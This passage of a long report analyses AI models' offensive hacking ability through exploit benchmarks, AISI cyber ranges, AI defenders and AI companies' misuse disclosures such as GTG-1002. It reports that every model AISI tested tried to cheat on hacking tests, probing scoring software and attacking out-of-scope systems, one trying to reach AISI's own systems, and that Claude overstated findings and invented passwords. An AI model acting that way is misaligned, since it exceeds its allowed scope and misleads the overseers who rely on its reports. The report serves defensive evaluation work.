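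Moonshot removed security-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from its practice tasks for reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model is rewarded for good results, but kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with defences turned on. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to gain control (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The older K3 had solved 33.3%.

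Removing the security material had a limited effect. The new model would have gained 57 points on K3 with it and still gained 48 without it. About five-sixths of the improvement therefore came from something else, presumably better general coding and more practice at long tasks.

Allowing three attempts may make the effect look smaller than it was. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, the drop in success rate from 90.5% to 81% over three attempts would correspond to a drop from 54% to 43% on a single attempt. The failure rate over three attempts also doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. A developer might reasonably consider this reduction in success worthwhile, especially since the restriction stays with the model after somebody downloads it.

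The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer left the material out from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so it may have kept whatever security skills K3 already had. Anyone who downloads the weights can continue the training and might restore some of the lost skill. The cost of doing that matters more than the 9.5 points, but nobody has published a measurement of it for this model.

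Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored higher on Moonshot's own test, at 85.7%. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model performed comparably to Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. If Moonshot's experience is typical, an excellent open-weight coding model will probably also be strong at writing exploits.

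### How far to trust the scores

A model can do well on a disclosed flaw because its training data included the answer. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench consists of 405 programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability tested, possibly in part because of published accounts of the original attacks. ExploitGym guards against this better, because many of its flaws have no public exploit and the judge rejects runs that merely reproduce a known one. ExploitBench uses only flaws from after 2023, but that protection weakens as newer models train on more recent text.

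The tasks are also easier in some respects than attacking deployed software. ExploitGym supplies a triggering input, and its version of V8 runs alone instead of inside a full browser. In one closely studied run, GPT-5.4 gained control of V8 but could not do so after the researchers restored the defences.

Other features of the tests lower the scores. The agents got one attempt, one set of instructions and no specialised tools, and some of the flaws gave an attacker no control. Across all models and time limits, the agents solved 239 different ExploitGym tasks, 82 more than the best model solved in two hours. An attacker who tried several models could therefore do better than any single model's score. ExploitGym also leaves out Windows. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* partly filled that gap in September 2026 by introducing KEX-bench, which has 45 tasks from 40 known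 flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels.

Comparing scores across benchmarks is risky because, as Nie and colleagues found, assessment methods in this field are often incomparable. The number of attempts alone can change a score greatly. ExploitGym counts one attempt, Moonshot's test three and SCONE-Bench eight. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds half the time would score 50% with one attempt, 87.5% with three and 99.6% with eight.

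In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it examined had tried to break the rules of its hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the scoring software for answers. In one task that a configuration error had made impossible, a model tried to reach AISI's own systems through an outside service.

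The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates for the five models, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic. They ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. AISI detected the attempts with an AI monitor and regards the figures as minimums because the monitor may have missed some. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often. Asking the models about their cheating helped little, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was no more reliable, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced none in 87% of its cheating cases.

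These were attempts to cheat, which distort a score mainly when they succeed and nobody notices. AISI's staff review the transcripts behind its published results by hand, and to their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. If all of GPT-5.4's detected attempts had succeeded and counted, they would have added at most 14 points to its score. An error of that size wouldn't overturn the finding that models have improved enormously since 2024, but it is larger than the 9.5-point effect of Moonshot's training change. Small differences between models' scores therefore mean little unless someone has checked how the models got their answers.

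Rule-breaking also matters less to an attacker than to a tester. Looking up a published exploit spoils a test of skill, but the exploit can still be used to break into unpatched systems. This doesn't work for undisclosed flaws, so the zero-day exploit that Google attributed to AI is stronger evidence of skill than another high score on old flaws.

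## Tests of whole attacks on simulated networks

An exploit covers only one stage of an attack chain, and researchers use cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out the others. An agent gets a goal and a starting point in a simulated network, then works without help until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. AISI's best result in April 2026 was three completed attacks in ten attempts on a small, weakly defended network. By November, it was twelve in twelve on a much better protected network. In most of these tests, though, nobody was monitoring the network for attacks.

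### What a range adds to single tasks

Two models can score almost equally on single tasks even when only one of them can carry out a whole attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of OpenAI's model, reports average scores on short network-attack tasks of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI has built, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different. GPT-5.6 Sol was also further behind on finding and exploiting flaws (85% against 100%), which Zero Energy required a lot of. But small differences per step also compound over a long chain, as in the earlier arithmetic.

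In a long attack, unlike a short task, an agent may learn something in the first hour that it can't use until the tenth, on a different machine. By then, the record of its work may be too long for the model to read at once, so the software around the model condenses the older parts. If this removes the useful detail, the agent has to find it again. The agent also has to choose between several unpromising leads and decide when to give up on one. Benchmarks that specify the program and the flaw don't test these decisions.

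Testers usually report how many runs reached the goal and how far the average run got. The number of completed runs is closer to what an attacker cares about, but weaker models all score zero, so it can't be used to rank them. Average progress can, but it doesn't measure how much of the attacker's goal was achieved. An attacker trying to steal a customer database may have stolen nothing after 31 of 32 steps, while one trying to sabotage the same network could have done serious damage by step 20.

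### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attacker's goal as taking sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones that the testers use to track progress. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could gain that access by itself. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

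AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Since three of Mythos Preview's runs completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly better than Opus 4.6. If every step had been equally hard, the unfinished runs would have stopped after about 12 steps. They got further, which suggests that a few hard steps later in the chain caused most of the failures.

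A larger computing budget seems to help an attacker most if they already have a strong model. Mythos Preview's average was still rising when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected further improvement beyond it. Older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early, according to The Decoder. Extra time on ExploitGym similarly helped Mythos Preview but not Opus 4.6.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed six of ten attacks, as mentioned earlier. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had finished it before. The earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network, before reaching the industrial equipment.

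With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six successes with a rate of about 26% to 88%, so the improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck. The first completed runs on Cooling Tower are harder to attribute to luck, because a model must be capable of finishing a range to complete it even once.

AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once somebody had given it access to the network. The range had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the agent had no reason to avoid detection.

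### Zero Energy

AISI designed Zero Energy to be more like a well-run company. It simulates the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build it and that NCSC helped review its security design. The designers of The Last Ones planted a route for the agent to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having no intentionally planted route. The agents therefore had to find any weakness themselves, and nobody could be certain in advance that there was one.

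AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest large models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with an unrelated technical fault cutting short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra might still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in 12 runs in a row about one time in forty. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but it might have done better with more time or different instructions.

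Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI spent five months building the network, which some coverage contrasted with the five-hour run, but nobody has reported how long human attackers would need to break into it.

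These times matter for detection as well as cost. An attack that began at six on a Friday evening would end before midnight at the speed of the fastest run, and at about half past nine on Saturday morning or lunchtime on Sunday at the two medians. All three would fit into a weekend when nobody is watching. If the attack began on a Tuesday evening, only the fastest would end before staff came back to work.

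The agents were given the objective but no advice on how to reach it. According to Zorz, AISI's technical report describes them as forming hypotheses, testing them experimentally, and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI also said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's scale. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that one criterion for that level is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. The national agencies had mostly forecast a lesser ability, to repeat known attacks faster.

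The most important caveat is that a configuration error in the range let the agents reach internal systems that should have been inaccessible at that stage. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began as if an attacker already had a foothold. The successes are still meaningful, because the error was accidental and real networks contain mistakes too. However, the 23 successful runs are evidence of what the models can do from inside a network, not of whether they can get in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

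AISI also tested the models with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so the results show what an attacker could do after getting past those safeguards, or with a future model that has none. OpenAI said it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and with extra vetting for customers who want broader access.

The network was in some ways easier to attack than many real ones, because one of Windows' built-in protections was off (it didn't work well in the simulation) and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. It was harder in another way, because it had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, any of which might have given the agents another way in. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record on Zero Energy, but Irregular found that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two results may be compatible, because "hardened"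 has no fixed meaning and Irregular's targets may have had protections that Zero Energy lacked.

AISI considers the results a lower bound, because better tools, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Zero Energy ran endpoint protection, software that watches individual machines for malicious activity, but it had no security team, human or AI, to respond to incidents. The software could have slowed the agents down, which makes the test harder than The Last Ones, but alerts that needed a response had no consequences. As Thesis9 points out, the result can't show whether the models would have avoided detection or kept their access on a live network.

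### How far behind the open-weight models are

An AI company's safeguards don't bind a downloaded model, so it matters how soon open-weight models can match today's best closed ones. AISI estimates the delay by finding the leading closed model that performed about as well as the open-weight one and counting the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

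The spread in the July estimate mostly reflects the difference between short tasks and whole attacks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on AISI's 70 short tasks, but on the simulated networks it matched only one from almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it came out. V4-Pro's lag on whole attacks was therefore longer than the headline estimate. AISI treats the results from simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks.

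GLM-5.2 also showed that early speed is a poor predictor of progress later in an attack. On average it reached the seventh step of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as the eleventh, but then it stalled. AISI can't tell from such results whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or was losing track of a long plan. The difference matters to defenders because an attacker might be able to supply a missing skill by hand, but would have to supervise an agent throughout if it couldn't keep to a plan.

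A full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, both open-weight models. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would be good value if they failed at different steps rather than all at the same one.

AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the big improvements seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that spring. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which AISI treats as representing the best closed models of June 2026, on three ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so it was four or five months behind the closed models, within the July estimate.

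Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished a small company network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. A difference of one run on each network doesn't suggest that the open-weight model is better. Neither model compromised Zero Energy.

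| AISI range | Defences | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | None | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 in April 2026, 6 of 10 for a newer version in May |
| Cooling Tower | None | Newer Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Stronger security, no active human defenders | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10; Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life, harder version | Stronger security, no active human defenders | Kimi K3.1 Pro: one; Mythos 5: none |
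| Zero Energy | Automatic endpoint protection, nobody responding | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5: none |

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and AISI did not have to modify the model or trick it into cooperating. Each successful attack cost about $42. If failed runs cost about the same and three in ten runs succeed, an attacker would pay about $140 per success on Doing Life, still very little for a compromised company network.

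OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the delay stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. NCSC also thinks open-weight models will likely reach the level of today's best closed models during 2027. The date is uncertain because it depends on a few companies' release plans, but the abilities AISI saw in Zero Energy will probably not stay limited to models with safeguards for long.

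### Adding a defender

AISI's ranges have no defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues added AI agents as defenders and compared an AI attacker's results with and without them. Many of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes one of the defending models, or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied some of the networks.

When unopposed, the attacker captured every flag in one commercial practice lab in 77 minutes and about half the flags on a larger network of 15 machines. It captured 67 of 164 flags (41%) across eight scenarios on MHBench, an open-source set of simulated networks. It also took control of every professional range the researchers tried.

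The researchers report attacker success rates of 0% to 55% with a defender present. The attacker had previously captured all the flags on two MHBench networks, one with six machines and one with 30, but it captured none against their most effective defensive set-up. On a military-style network, it went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. The defender did less well on a simulated company network, where it slowed the attacker to a third of its former speed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%.

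Comparing the two sets of figures makes the effect look smaller than it was, because the 41% is an overall score for eight scenarios, including large ones that the attacker couldn't finish even without opposition. In the direct comparisons the researchers highlight, the unopposed attacker had succeeded more or less completely. In a later paper, some of the same researchers describe the reduction as "by 0–55%", which would be a much weaker effect, but the fall from 16 machines to none shows that the original wording, "to 0–55%", is correct.

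The choice of defender mattered a great deal on the company network. Alias Robotics' own model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker there ten times faster than the other defender, the larger Opus 4.6. Yet the attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender. alias2-mini had not changed the network's passwords and had locked itself out, which shows that early detection isn't enough without a competent response. The headline figure of 0–55% doesn't cover alias2-mini's defense of this network.

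Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, ran 20 further experiments, each with a defender. The attacker was always Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five well-known hacking groups. The researchers tested each imitation against two defending models on two networks. The defender had half an hour to prepare, and each experiment lasted about six hours in total. An attack counted as successful if it gained control of the network's central accounts or spread to three or more machines.

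All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, compromising between 2 and 12 machines each, while all ten on the military network failed. This was true regardless of which group the attacker imitated or which defender was used. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the attacker used the defender's own management software. Software that can reach every machine in a network is as useful to an intruder as to a defender, so it needs at least as much protection as the machines it manages.

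Balassone and colleagues had no undefended runs for comparison, so it is unclear whether the defenders deserve credit for the military network's record. By their account of the earlier study, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours in total to take over a military-grade network completely, compared with four hours for a company network. In the new experiments the attacker had about five and a half hours. The researchers reply that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of workable routes and were repeating the same scans well before the end. That fairly describes what the agents did, but the 48-hour result suggests that such a network does contain workable routes, so either the defenders had closed them or the agents had not yet found them. A 48-hour run against a defender would help to settle the question.

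Newer models are also more capable than the one these defences faced. Opus 4.6 completed half of The Last Ones on average, and the models that solved Zero Energy are much stronger. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defenders will keep up because both sides can use the same improved models. That seems plausible for an organisation that buys the best model available and gives it the authority to act. Many organisations will do neither, and the alias2-mini result suggests that having a weaker defender can sometimes be no better than having no defender at all.

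### Completing an attack and going unnoticed

Range tests provide strong evidence that AI can automate the middle of an attack chain. On AISI's ranges, people set a goal and the agent made every later decision, in some runs for more than 40 hours. That fits the highest level of automation for the part of the attack the ranges cover. But people chose the target and provided the starting position, and the ranges leave out selling stolen data or collecting a ransom.

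Success rates don't show whether the attacks would have gone unnoticed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted captured flags and machines. They also compared how quickly two defenders noticed the attacker, but an agent that set off an alarm in its first minute and then took every machine would still have got a perfect score. Balassone and colleagues measured stealth separately, recording how long the defender took to notice the attack and what revealed it. Their definition of a successful attack ignores stealth, so their ten successes may include attacks that the defender noticed. Their ten failures may also include attacks that went unnoticed, because a defender can block an attack it never sees by fixing a weakness beforehand.

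A defender in such an experiment is also unusually alert, because it starts work half an hour before the attack and has nothing else to do. A real security team may go for months without a serious intrusion, and has to pick out the signs of one from ordinary staff activity. A better test of stealth would include that activity, not tell the defenders whether an attack was coming, and count how many runs reached the goal before anyone noticed. AISI said in April that it planned to test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but Zero Energy had only the automatic part.

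The most direct evidence on stealth from these evaluations comes from Irregular, which scores evasion separately from other skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though Astra, the newer model, was much better at completing a whole attack in Zero Energy. StealthBench's finding that models often gave themselves away is consistent with this. Two models from one company are a small sample, and short tasks may not reflect how conspicuous an agent becomes over fifteen hours in a monitored network. Still, the results give no reason to assume that models improve at stealth as fast as they improve at breaking in.

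## What AI companies' own records show

On a cyber range, the testers have a log of everything the agent did. In a real attack, the AI company whose model the attacker used often has the nearest equivalent. Anthropic has published accounts, based on such records, of intrusions in which AI did most of the hands-on work, though people usually still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the results.

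### What the host of a model can see

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. An agent built on such a model usually sends the model the result of each action, so the company receives the instructions, the model's decisions and much of what the agent found.

Suppose an agent tries a stolen password on forty computers at a shipping firm and gets into one. The firm's logs may show one successful sign-in and some failed ones. The AI company may have the operator's original request, the file where the agent found the password, the name of the computer it got into and the model's plan for using it. If the same account attacked five other firms that week, the AI company also has a record of those attacks, while each victim has evidence only of its own. The AI company may also learn of a break-in before the victim does.

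The company's record contains much less when a person uses the model only for advice or code. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used ChatGPT to write and debug components. OpenAI had the conversations and the code, but it could not verify what the developer did elsewhere. An attacker who hands more of the work to a hosted model therefore gives its host a fuller record. This counts against the idea that automation removes traces, at least while attackers prefer hosted models.

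Even an agent's record has gaps. The company can't see what the operators did by hand or what another company's model did for them, and it usually can't follow stolen data to a buyer. If the agent starts a program and never reads the output, the company may not have it either. The model's statements about its progress can also be false, as Anthropic found in the best-known case.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. This case is the source of the earlier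 figure that models carried out 80–90% of an intrusion.

People chose the targets and built the framework, the software that divided the work among many copies of Claude and kept track of the results. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building the framework the hardest part of the whole system. Once an operator had entered a target, Claude surveyed the network, looked for flaws and prepared exploits. A person then decided whether to go ahead with the attack. People also decided whether Claude could use stolen passwords to reach other machines, and which data to take and keep.

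Anthropic gives two examples of this division of labour. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploit. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. CyberScoop counted at least four points in the attack chain where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back for more work. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic.

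### Where the 80–90% comes from

Anthropic says it based the figure on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person to approve each one. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out. Anthropic considers this a sign that Claude was analysing the stolen material itself rather than explaining it to someone.

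These observations are good evidence that many steps ran without approval, but calculating a percentage from them requires a way to count work, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted. Suppose an agent attacking one target makes 3,000 requests in eight hours, and a person spends 20 minutes approving four of them. The person did about 0.1% of the work by number of actions and 4% by time. If the person also spent 240 hours building the framework and used it on 30 such targets, the human share of the time rises to about half.

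In Anthropic's two examples, the person's share of the time is about 3–5% if the short reviews went with the short runs. Anthropic puts human effort at 10–20% overall, so it must have included other work or counted differently. Klein estimated that the same operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. That estimate may be more useful to defenders, who care how many such operations a group can run, but he did not explain how he arrived at it.

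Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The errors also weaken the case for retries, because an agent that mistakes a failed step for a success has no reason to repeat it. Newer models seem to have improved. GPT-6.2 Astra could hardly have completed Zero Energy in all twelve attempts if it had often made this mistake.

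SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10–17%, or three to five of the 30 targets. It said this could reflect either effective defences or serious limits in the AI-driven approach. Nobody knows how the same group would have done against the same targets without AI. A handful of successes may still be a good result for an operator who can attack 30 organisations at once.

### The missing indicators

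The announcement drew a lot of criticism. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are details such as internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, which defenders can search for in their logs. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* made the same complaint and rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Some critics called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

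Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. Recipients could look for the group in their own networks, but a small company without such an agreement could not, and outside researchers had no way to check Anthropic's account.

But indicators would not have settled the main dispute, which was over how much of the work a model had done. A victim who found the listed addresses in its logs could confirm only that the group had been there. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported doubts about the claim, and testing it would require excerpts from Anthropic's own records. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic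 credit for disclosing the attacks but asked for more useful details than indicators: how often people had intervened, where the model had made things up and which tasks standard tools could have done anyway.

Beaumont also said that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Anthropic agrees about the tools, which were overwhelmingly open-source programs for security testing. If Beaumont is also right about detection, a well-monitored victim could have noticed the attack with ordinary equipment, which would weaken the fear that such attacks leave no traces. AI could still have saved the group a lot of labour, since automating familiar work can save as much time as inventing something new.

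The usage records also helped with attribution. Klein told CyberScoop that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop during a Chinese holiday. These are weak clues on their own, because other people in the region keep similar hours and a careful group could fake them. Klein also cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese state groups, and targets that matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The overlaps would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish them. SC Media noted that no government had publicly confirmed the attribution at the time.

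Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose owner was likely to detect them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that they found the model convenient and capable enough to risk losing some accounts. Other espionage groups kept using Claude for months after the publicity, which favours this explanation.

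### August 2025 to September 2026

In August 2025, before GTG-1002, Anthropic reported an extortion case. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to automate nearly every part of a series of attacks, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Claude chose which data to steal, worked out suitable ransoms from the victims' financial records and wrote the ransom notes.

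In November, Anthropic called the GTG-1002 espionage campaign an escalation from the earlier extortion case, in which it said people had been "very much in the loop". But GTG-1002's operators made the final decision about which data to take, while the extortionist left that decision to Claude. The espionage campaign was more autonomous in the number of actions that ran without supervision, but less autonomous in the number of important decisions left to the model.

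Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Attacker, and when Anthropic reported the case | Work done by AI | Work and decisions left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist, August 2025 | Nearly every stage, including the choice of data and the size of ransoms | Directing the operation |
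| GTG-1002, November 2025 | An estimated 80–90% of tactical work | Choosing targets; approving exploits, the use of stolen passwords and the final theft |
| Russian espionage group, September 2026 | Phishing, rebuilding malware, sorting stolen data | Each targeting decision; adjusting the automated workflows |
| Group in China's Hunan province, September 2026 | Searching for flaws around the clock; collecting public documents on a schedule | Developing the system; using its results in intrusions |
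| Affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group, September 2026 | Nearly all the work in one theft that affected about 200 companies | Setting general goals |
| French-speaking hacktivist, September 2026 | Reconnaissance, code review, much of the programming | Choosing political targets |

The clearest change is that, according to Anthropic, the operating model it had documented in one suspected state group in 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Some attackers used frameworks that anyone can download, so they did not have to build what Klein had called the hardest part.

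The hacktivist worked alone and tracked 42 organisations connected with European politics, gaining internal access to at least 14. That is a third of the targets, about two to three times GTG-1002's rate, but small political organisations are probably easier to break into than technology companies and governments, so the higher rate is weak evidence that the AI had improved. The campaign was still larger than many people would have expected from a lone amateur.

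Two members of the Hunan group were undergraduates. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and in other research the group used its own laboratory to confirm several previously unknown flaws. This partly contradicts NCSC's expectation that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, although the students weren't novices. They were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, personal details that are seldom found in a victim's server logs.

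Attacks were also fast. ShinyHunters affiliates got from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

The Russian group's agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt any that the products detected. This supports the premise that AI can make signatures less useful, but Anthropic says only that attackers can outrun new signatures "at least in theory". Anthropic also had a record of the rebuilding, because the group used Claude to do it.

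The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices, phishing and other familiar methods, and none of the operations depended on a wholly new technique. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. In most cases people still chose targets, reviewed results and arranged to make money. Only narrower tasks ran without human involvement, such as a scheduled job that copied files from victims' cloud storage. Google's November 2026 case, which involved no human at any stage, was more autonomous than any in Anthropic's published accounts.

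For several of the 2026 cases, Anthropic published indicators, including internet addresses the attackers used. This answers part of Beaumont's complaint. Easterly's questions are harder to answer, because a list of addresses doesn't show how often a person stepped in.

### OpenAI's different picture

OpenAI's October 2025 report reached a much less dramatic conclusion than Anthropic did a month later. It describes Russian-, Korean- and Chinese-language users who wanted help with malware or phishing. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive capabilities, and said attackers were adding AI to their existing routines. Many of their requests, such as translating text or changing code, were in what OpenAI calls a grey zone because ordinary users could make the same requests.

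The two companies' findings are compatible. OpenAI's users got help with pieces of work that they presumably used elsewhere, while GTG-1002 had an agent acting inside victims' networks. Both companies described familiar techniques, but a model can save an attacker a great deal of labour even when it provides no new ones.

OpenAI's 2026 reports don't allow a proper comparison with Anthropic's later cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, covers scams and influence operations, which spread propaganda under false identities. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, is also about influence operations, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. Intruders may have used ChatGPT less than Claude, or OpenAI may have caught fewer of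 them or kept the cases private. The published reports don't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right.

### How typical the published cases are

Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable ones and not typical misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) take a broader view in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted what each account did into ATT&CK's categories.

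Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. About two-thirds (560) worked on malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used the model for lateral movement inside a victim's network. GTG-1002 and the ShinyHunters affiliates therefore belong to a small minority. GTG-1002 stood out because its framework linked its techniques into a chain. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers whom Anthropic considered medium-risk.

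Attackers seem to have become more dangerous during the year. The share that Anthropic rated medium-risk or higher on its own scale rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. The rating combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm, so it doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, but they also saw more requests for help with work inside networks, which fits a real change in behaviour.

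The sample is also biased toward agent use, because the researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and agents leave more detail than brief conversations do. That may be one reason why 80% of the accounts in the study had used Claude Code. The figures describe the misuse that Anthropic caught and could reconstruct, which may differ a lot from misuse in general.

### What the companies miss

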